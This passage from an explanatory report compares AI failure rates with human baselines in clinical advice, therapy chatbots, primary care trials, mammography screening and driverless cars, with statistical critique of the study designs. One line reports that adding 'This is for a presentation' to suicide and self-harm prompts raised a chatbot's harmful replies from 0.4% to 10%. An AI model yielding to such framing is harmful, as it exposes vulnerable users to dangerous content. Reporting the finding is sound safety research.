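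One case concerns a woman with advanced melanoma whose blood pressure became unstable after an immunotherapy infusion. She wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with extra medication and a slower infusion.

The main analysis covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the best system's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and following the worst system's advice could do so in 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors across all models.

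These rates assume that someone follows the advice as a complete plan. The grading software often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and many of the omissions were counselling or follow-up steps that a doctor reading the advice might add anyway. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe the selected cases, not how often harm occurs in real care.

The 1,000 variants also add less evidence than their number suggests, because a system that misses something in one version of a case tends to miss it in the others. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case. With 11 versions of each, the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information is between

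1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.85) = 116 and 1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 183.

A rate of 2.9% therefore rests on only a handful of distinct mistakes.

### What the 101 physicians' scores can show

Wu and colleagues also gave the 100 original cases to 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The order was random. The same software graded their plans using the same marking scheme.

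The physicians scored higher when they were allowed to use AI. Those who used it scored higher still, but they had chosen to use it, so the AI may not explain the whole difference. Even with AI, the physicians scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have outscored GPT-5.4, so they must have known things that it missed.

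It is tempting to set the models' 2.9% to 24.6% beside a severe-harm rate for physicians, but Wu and colleagues compare the two groups on a different measure, called F1. It combines precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of all appropriate actions that the plan includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In both shares, an action counts for more if getting it wrong could do more harm. A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24.

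A physician's F1 can't be converted into a severe-harm rate. Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission could cause severe harm and three whose omission could cause moderate harm. One physician leaves out the first action, and another leaves out the other three. Each misses 24 of the 48 points, so both have 50% recall and, if they recommended nothing inappropriate, an F1 of 67%. But only the first physician's plan could cause severe harm. The study shows that the leading models wrote better plans by this marking scheme, but not how often the physicians' plans could have caused severe harm, so the physicians' rate can't be compared with 2.9%.

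The choice of cases may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage. A primary care doctor had wanted help with every case, and the physicians being compared were generalists. Nobody selected cases that had stumped an AI. Language models also proposed the actions in the marking scheme, so a physician might get no credit for a good idea that none of those models had suggested. The comparison is still useful for a patient who must wait weeks for a specialist, because the realistic alternative to AI advice is a generalist's own plan. It is much less informative about routine visits, where generalists seldom need help.

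### Sixteen therapists and ten prompts

The best-known comparison in psychotherapy is much smaller. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten prompts, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. One is the question about New York bridges described earlier. Each prompt came with a narrow question for grading the reply, such as whether it tells a user who says they are dead that they are probably alive.

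The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 2, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and five chatbots then open to the public: Pi, Serena, Noni, and therapist bots from Character.ai and OpenAI's GPT Store. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, Llama 2 did far worse, and the public chatbots averaged about 50%. The language models almost always handled mania well, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to only about 45% of prompts on delusions.

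According to an appendix to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, the researchers hired the therapists through Upwork, a freelancing website, for 30 dollars an hour. The therapists had been licensed for seven years on average, and each saw only half of the prompts. That makes about 80 answers, of which about six were inappropriate. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of appropriate answers would run from roughly 85% to 97%. That is narrow enough to show that the therapists did better than chatbots that answered appropriately 50% of the time, but too wide to provide a failure rate for the profession.

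The grading also differed, with one researcher marking the therapists' answers by hand and GPT-4o marking the language models'. This probably mattered little, because the questions were so narrow that human graders almost always agreed when they checked a sample. A more serious concern is that a therapist answering five written prompts for a study may take more care than one at the end of a working day.

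On the study's web page, Moore and colleagues respond to the suggestion that AI could at least replace bad therapists. They argue that all therapists must be able to recognise and calm a crisis, and that the models they tested fall short of this minimum. But the study averaged its results for 16 therapists, so it can't show whether bad therapists meet this minimum either.

The result applies to older models, the newest with a stated version being a GPT-4o release from November 2024. On the ten prompts, larger models did no better overall than smaller ones, and Moore and colleagues doubted that ordinary scaling would fix the problem. But Llama 2, an older model, scored much lower, which they took as a sign that some safety practices were improving models over time. Later tests, which use different prompts, also give some reason to think that newer models have improved. In *DelusionEval* (2026),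 a test of how chatbots respond to delusions, GPT-5.4 scored between 1.2 and 41.1 on four kinds of delusional behaviour, where a lower score is better. GPT-4o scored between 36.7 and 80.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 between 12.3 and 51.8.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested current products in simulated crises and found five or more "red flags" in 10% to 23% of trials with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 58% to 95% of trials with companion apps. These results also depend on the severity threshold. If one red flag counts as a failure, GPT-5.5's rate is 48.3% and Claude Sonnet 5's is 46.7%. Neither test repeats the ten prompts, so they can't show whether current models would match the therapists' 93%.

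### Borrowed human baselines

Recruiting clinicians is expensive, so some researchers take their human baseline from earlier work. Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and his colleagues did this in a study of 65 students with mild to moderate distress. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that each student had one 30-minute session with a chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on a standard 66-point scale of therapist competence. The researchers then averaged human therapists' scores from 18 earlier studies that used the same scale.

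The humans averaged 40.3 points and the chatbot 38.1. The difference was not statistically significant against the six earlier studies with the best methods, though that doesn't prove the two were equally good. The chatbot scored better than the humans on general skills such as empathy and worse on specific techniques.

Raters used the same scale for the chatbot and the human therapists, but other conditions differed. The therapists had different clients, possibly with more severe problems, and different raters. The scale was designed for recordings, in which raters can hear a therapist's tone of voice, but the chatbot's raters had only text and knew that an AI had written it. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the chatbot's score relative to the therapists' by two points.

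The borrowed average still helps in judging the chatbot's failure rate. The chatbot reached 40 points, the usual threshold for adequate competence, in only 30 of 65 sessions. The human average was barely above that threshold, so many of the human sessions presumably fell below it too.

A baseline taken from another study may also come from the wrong people. In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues asked models whether they would work with, live near or befriend people with various mental illnesses. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. The only human answers available for comparison came from a 2018 survey of the American public, not from therapists. GPT-4o showed less stigma than the public towards depression and about the same towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia.

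*Mind Companion* (2026) compares therapists' existing replies with GPT-5.2's replies to the same cases. Eleven raters, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, read a therapist's reply and one by GPT-5.2 without knowing which was which. They gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 for overall quality and the therapists 3.52. They also judged 90% of GPT-5.2's replies consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, the approach the system was meant to follow, compared with 38% of the therapists'. But the therapists had not written their replies for this comparison, and a single reply may look weak on its own even if it makes sense in a longer session.

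| Study | Human baseline | Same cases? | Same grading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 101 recruited physicians | Yes | Yes, by software |
| Moore and colleagues, ten prompts | 16 recruited therapists | Mostly; each saw half the prompts | No |
| *Mind Companion* | Therapists' existing replies | Yes | Yes, by blinded experts |
| Herbener's study, reported by Dolan | Average of 18 earlier studies | No | Same scale, different raters |

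### When experts disagree about what is safe

Even with the same cases and graders, a failure rate depends on what the graders consider a failure. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute practice session together, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the likelihood of harm.

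The psychiatrists agreed very little. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists differed more over responses about suicide and self-harm than over those about attention deficit disorder, where the stakes are lower.

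A low correlation can exaggerate disagreement. If all 360 responses were about equally good, there would be few real differences for the psychiatrists to agree on. Even for suicide, their ratings were on average only about 0.6 points from the mean of the three. But some of the gaps between psychiatrists were too consistent to be noise. On how well a response made clear the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another never went below 3. The stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other accepted a response that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If a score of 2 counts as a failure, the failure rate for the same responses is at least 92% or zero, depending on which of the two rated them.

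More raters wouldn't necessarily settle this. When the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists' ratings of safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). Jafari argues that averaging such ratings steers an AI towards a response that no expert considers ideal.

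A comparison between AI and humans can still be valid despite some disagreement among graders. If the same psychiatrists grade both sets of answers without knowing the source, a strict grader marks both down, and the difference between them may stay the same. This doesn't work when a standard applies to only one side, such as reminding the user that they are talking to an AI.

The doctors who rated actions for NOHARM seem to have agreed much more. Their three ratings were within two points of each other, on a nine-point scale, for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Agreeing on whether a patient needs a blood test is probably easier than agreeing on whether a message is empathetic. The researchers had also kept only cases in which all the reviewing specialists approved the recommended advice. But two points is a generous margin. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 stand for mild, moderate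 and severe potential harm, so three doctors could count as agreeing even if one thought an omission mildly harmful and another thought it severely harmful. This is presumably why Wu and colleagues required unanimity before calling an error severe.

### Automated judges of harm

Human experts are too slow and costly to grade thousands of answers, so many tests use a language model as the judge. How well this works depends on the task. NOHARM's software only checks whether a piece of advice includes an action that doctors have already rated. Its agreement with physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

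Automated judges do worse when they have to assess the harm themselves. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, the November 2026 audit described earlier, the automated judge rated 50.0% of AI decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinical standard rated only 23.5% that way, with a kappa of 0.21 between them. These figures imply that about 17% of decisions were unsafe by both ratings. So only about a third of the decisions the judge flagged were unsafe by the clinical standard, and the judge missed more than a quarter of those that were. Halving the judge's total would give roughly the right rate, but it would often count the wrong decisions as unsafe.

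The clinical standard is itself uncertain. In a pilot for the audit, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16 on a similar scale. The audit found that 55.2% of the AI runs that reached an acceptable diagnosis in one hospital's cases had included a potentially unsafe decision along the way. But it did not grade human doctors, and nobody can say whether that rate is worse than ordinary care without grading the hospital's own doctors step by step.

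*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, shows how a high percentage of agreement can mislead. Its judge agreed with two experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of 100 sample dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. When most dialogues are harmful, a judge that labels nearly all of them harmful will agree with the experts most of the time.

Different judges also produce different rates. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score 2,849 medical answers for several kinds of harm. One judge's scores for social harm averaged about twice the panel's mean, and another's scores for factual harm averaged 0.4 times the mean. They used the median of the five scores to limit any one judge's influence. The median can't correct an error that most of the judges share, and one of the five models had also written all the answers.

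An automated judge may still rank systems correctly when its absolute scores are unreliable. In *Mind Companion*, both the judge and the experts placed GPT-5.2 above the human therapists, but the judge gave it an overall score of 6.65 and the experts gave it 5.30. Comparing the judge's score for the AI with the experts' score for the therapists would have increased the AI's lead from 1.78 points to 3.13 without any change in its replies.

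### Simulated patients

A single prompt can't test how a conversation develops, so some researchers have a second AI play the patient. In VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, the simulated patient talks with the chatbot for up to 20 exchanges, and a third AI rates the conversation. VERA-MH's developers checked these ratings against clinicians' ratings. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites reliability figures of 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI rater and the clinicians' consensus, far better than in Jafari and colleagues' study. VERA-MH covers a narrower subject and uses broader categories, such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which may make agreement easier.

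*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the validation study, reports that the judge gave "high potential for harm" in 21.8% of 450 ratings. Each rating was compared with those of three individual clinicians, and across these 1,350 comparisons the judge underestimated the risk in 4.5% and overestimated it in 3.9%. But the 4.5% is a share of all comparisons, including those where nobody saw a serious risk. From these figures, clinicians gave the "high potential for harm" rating about 300 times, and the judge missed 61 of these, or one in five.

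The therapist epachesky, in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, points out that only six clinicians took part in the VERA-MH check. Their most common disagreement was also the most extreme, with one clinician seeing high potential for harm where another saw best practice. Of two similar tests, MindEval used four clinicians and SIM-VAIL used none. The test conversations, at 10 to 20 exchanges, are also much shorter than those of people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

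Simulated patients may not write as real ones do. Stamatis and colleagues warn that simulated patients tend to be unrealistically agreeable. Real patients can also write in ways a test designer would be unlikely to think of. One user of the chatbot Ash had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". The product's safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code.

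*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a simulation in which 34.4% of interactions with popular character-based chatbots "led to psychological deterioration". That deterioration was in the questionnaire scores of simulated users, so the figure can't be compared with the 4% of therapy patients who got worse in the trials described earlier. A fairer comparison would still use simulated users, but human therapists would type replies to the same ones, and the same judge would rate both sets of conversations.

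### From a hard-case rate to a real-use rate

A test of rare, difficult cases can help to estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use if one knows how common those cases are. The method is to weight each type of case by its share of traffic:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of traffic × failure rate) over all types of case.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of tests with messages that suggest suicidal thinking, and such messages make up 0.05% of its traffic, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. They add 10% × 0.05% = 0.005% to the overall failure rate, or one failure per 20,000 messages. The other types of message then have to be added. The remaining figures in this table are invented:

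| Type of message | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Adds to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 0.05% | 10% | 0.005% |
| Other health questions | 5% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Everything else | 94.95% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.031% |

Although the chatbot fails on a much smaller share of the health questions than of the messages about suicide, the health questions account for about five times as many failures. Those failures may be much less serious, though, so it is better to report each level of severity separately.

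A fair comparison between a chatbot and therapists has to give each type of case the same weight for both. Suppose a chatbot and a therapist each fail in 10% of conversations involving suicidal thinking, but these make up 0.05% of the chatbot's conversations and 5% of the therapist's. The failures would add 0.005 percentage points to the chatbot's overall failure rate and 0.5 to the therapist's, even though the two handle suicidal people equally well.

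The weighting assumes that the test cases resemble real cases of the same type. Hard-case tests such as OpenAI's don't meet this assumption, by design. Small changes in wording can also affect the failure rate. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash produced harmful content in 0.4% of its replies to a published set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and in 10.0% when they added "This is for a presentation". Anyone weighting these results would need to know how often real users give such an excuse.

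The share of conversations that involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm is uncertain too. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash and found six that did (1.0%). With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%, and any estimate based on it would vary just as widely. Automated detectors can search more conversations, but their false alarms may inflate the share.

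The types must also cover all the traffic without overlapping, and the system tested must be the one people use. Stamatis and colleagues tested the general-purpose models through developer interfaces, without any extra safeguards a company might add.

A random sample of real conversations avoids most of these assumptions. Ash had provided crisis resources in all six conversations that clinicians identified. If a sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.005% would take a random sample of 60,000 conversations with no failures. Testing the rare cases separately takes far fewer conversations, provided the test cases are typical of what real users write.

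## Trials and matched comparisons in real use

A written test shows what advice an AI or a clinician gives, but not what happens to the patient afterwards. Researchers can find that out with a randomised trial. They let chance decide who gets the AI, and then count the same events in the same way in both groups. If the groups are large, they will contain about the same mix of mild and severe cases. The denominator and the severity threshold are also the same for both. Even a poor detection rate does less damage than usual, because it cancels out:

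(true AI rate × detection rate) ÷ (true human rate × detection rate) = true AI rate ÷ true human rate.

Comparing failure rates between groups works only if researchers are equally likely to notice a failure in either group, so the people judging the outcomes shouldn't know which group a patient was in. Even then, a low detection rate leaves fewer failures to count, which makes the result less certain.

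Most of the medical trials below compare clinicians who have an AI tool with clinicians who don't. So they measure the failure rate of clinicians working with AI, which may be quite different from the AI's failure rate on its own.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Most patients at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can ignore it.

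Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits involved AI, then scored a random sample of 5,666 visit records from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The published reductions imply roughly these error rates once the clinicians had got used to the tool:

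| Aspect of care | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These errors are a poor measure of harm to patients. By this standard, clinicians made a treatment error in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they were not feeling better. The figure was 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 39% of patients answered the call.

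The physicians also judged only the records, not the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. A fuller note might get a better score even if the patient got the same care. The physicians agreed with one another only a little more than expected by chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, but the ratings could still show a false one if the physicians shared a preference for detailed notes. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

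A study in Nigeria gives some reason to worry about judging care from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano examined patients, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patients, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Because both versions concerned the same patient, differences in illness could not affect the comparison.

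Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The AI led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The tool and the health workers' training were different from Penda's, so this doesn't refute the Kenyan result, but it suggests that some of the improvement Korom and colleagues measured may be in the notes rather than in patients' care.

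### What twelve safety reports can show

Penda's staff can file a safety report when a patient comes to harm or nearly does. They filed 12 during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Each group had one death.

The rate was 3.4 reports per 10,000 visits with AI and 2.6 without, or about 30% higher with AI. But with only 12 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.35 to 5.2, so the data are consistent with the tool cutting the rate of such events by almost two thirds or multiplying it by five.

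AI Consult ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the reviewers could see what it would have told them. In three of the five cases in that group, including the death of a young adult with chest pain, it had produced red alerts that might have prevented the failure. In the group with AI, three of the seven cases involved warnings that clinicians ignored or possibly never saw. One of these was the death of an infant with low oxygen levels early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. In another three, the AI failed to suggest a safer course, for instance when a clinician prescribed a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had created a new danger.

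That is reassuring about these 12 cases, but staff reports can miss a lot. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites another study of an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which the AI made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of the total. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result, so counting injured patients would have missed this advice.

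*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult that followed patients more closely. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

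After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because they had randomised clinicians rather than patients, which left the groups uneven. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI, and at another only 90 of 675 did. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows that AI changed the failure rate, though a large effect is unlikely. As in the earlier study, experts rated the AI group's notes more highly.

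The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and reviewers judged none of them related to the AI. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, describes the tool as safe, as does the paper's abstract. But the paper's discussion states that the lack of a difference is not evidence that care is equally safe with and without the tool. It gives an estimate of more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. The confidence interval for the odds of death or hospital admission ran from 70% lower with AI to 94% higher.

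### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to breast cancer screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each image, and helped them spot cancers.

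The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. This gives the trial an advantage over most studies of diagnostic error. When screening misses a growing cancer, doctors often find it later, so the researchers don't have to rely on an expert to judge whether the radiologist made a mistake.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
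|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not. Its confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference chance could easily produce. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the 12% fall as an established reduction.

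AI clearly found a larger share of cancers but did not clearly reduce the number missed. This is possible because the share also rises when screening finds more cancers and misses the same number. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the share found at screening would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. Most of the improvement in that share therefore did not depend on there being fewer interval cancers.

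Some of the 80 or so extra cancers would presumably have become dangerous after the two years of follow-up, and finding them early could save lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened is the better measure for comparing failure rates, because the denominator doesn't change when the AI finds more cancers. By that measure, screening with AI was about as safe as having two radiologists read every image, and Gommers and colleagues report that it also reduced the radiologists' workload. The trial doesn't show how the software would do without radiologists.

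### Therabot and the waiting list

One trial compared Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with no care. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report that the researchers used social media advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

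According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of outpatient therapy. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison depends on other studies, whose patients may have been more severely ill or had different reasons for seeking help. The 51% also includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment. The trial shows only how much better Therabot users did than people on the waiting list, some of whom may have put off looking for other help while they waited.

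An average improvement could also hide a few people who became much worse, so a fair comparison of failure rates with therapists would need the share of patients who deteriorated in each group. The trial has some information on the chatbot's own failures. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users spent about six hours each with Therabot, or roughly 640 hours in all, so staff corrected a reply about once every 49 hours.

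No matching figure exists for therapists, because nobody normally reads everything a therapist says and corrects the mistakes within hours. The trial also tested a chatbot under close human supervision, and an unsupervised version might do worse. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial that compares Therabot with an active treatment and with in-person therapy.

### Matching driverless cars with human drivers

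Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers mostly rely on matching instead of random assignment. Researchers compare the crashes and miles of a driverless fleet with those of the most similar human driving. Waymo publishes such a comparison for its own cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is another, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The 68% reduction in crashes mentioned earlier comes from this paper.

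Both comparisons first match place and road type, using human crashes and miles from the areas where Waymo operates and leaving out freeways. City streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so a national average would be the wrong baseline for a taxi service in San Francisco. Within each area, Waymo also weights the human crash rate in each small district by that district's share of Waymo's miles. If Waymo did 80% of its driving downtown, the downtown rate would get 80% of the weight in the human benchmark.

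Driverless cars and human drivers also need the same threshold for what counts as a crash. Federal rules made driverless-car companies report even the slightest contact. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. They then read each crash's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They kept 159, or 22%, including those where they answered "maybe".

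This step reverses the result. Of the 736 crashes, 372 happened while Waymo's cars were driving without a human at the wheel, over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Only 64 of the 372 passed the test, which lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28, 68% below the human rate. Including doubtful cases worked against Waymo, since counting only the 25 crashes the researchers felt sure about would have put its rate 88% below the human rate.

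Human drivers don't report every crash they should, so the human rate also needs correcting. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the human injury crash rate by 0.68 to account for these crashes raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% below the human rate, rather than 82% below. Teoh and colleagues instead left the human figures alone and removed the Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported.

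Both comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Fault is often disputed, and a driverless car might cause crashes by behaving in ways that other drivers don't expect, such as braking suddenly. Other cars would then hit it from behind, and their drivers would usually get the blame. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, although with only 13 such crashes this could be due to chance. They judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Comparing those 10 with all human crashes would make Waymo look 95% safer, but only because the human total would still include crashes that others had caused.

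Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Any airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The IIHS study, which covers a shorter period up to the end of 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The close agreement between the two comparisons is good evidence, because they handle unreported crashes differently. The mix of cities also makes little difference. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, while Los Angeles made up a large part of the human total. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there changes the overall reduction in police-reportable crashes from 68% to 67%.

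### Why San Francisco looks different

The agreement is weaker within individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Waymo's cars had 25 such crashes, compared with about 38 expected at the human rate, and with numbers this small the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. Waymo's own figures for the city show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two percentages are for different kinds of crash, but the IIHS reduction for injury crashes alone is still only 76%, based on just five Waymo crashes.

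Most of the disagreement is about human drivers. The human injury crash rate for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS study, a fivefold difference. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of 3.6. Geography probably explains much of the rest. The IIHS's human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time. The studies also cover different periods, and Teoh and colleagues found that many Californian crash records lacked coordinates, which made them harder to place in the right area.

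Waymo's method is the better match in principle because it compares driving on the same streets, but it requires more modelling by a company with an interest in the result. Outsiders can check the calculation because Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage for each small district. A comparison of chatbots with doctors would involve the same choice between a simple benchmark that includes the wrong patients and an adjusted one that requires readers to trust the modelling.

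### Limits of the driving comparison

The IIHS study is independent of Waymo's analysis, but it relies on the company's mileage and crash descriptions. A modest error in the mileage would not matter much, because Waymo's crash rate would match the human one only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it claimed. A bigger problem is that Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo had published suitable mileage. A company with a poor safety record has less reason to publish, so Waymo's results shouldn't be taken as typical of driverless cars.

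Deaths are too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars, but human drivers in the same areas have only about one per 50 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that even its larger mileage is too small for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it combines them with serious injuries.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. This partly explains the low injury rate, but not the 82% reduction in crashes that inflated an airbag, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

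Matching by place also doesn't measure safety in the places and on the roads that are left out. Both comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison, and the cities in its figures get hardly any snow. Injury counts also omit mistakes that hurt nobody, such as a driverless car entering a road closed for construction without injuring anyone. An AI's good record in one setting is weak evidence of its safety in another. For example, a chatbot that does well with mildly depressed users may not be safe for a user with psychosis.

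Both comparisons measure Waymo against the average human driver. That is the right baseline for judging whether its cars reduce crashes overall, but whether they should be held to a higher standard is a separate question.

### What a clinical version would need

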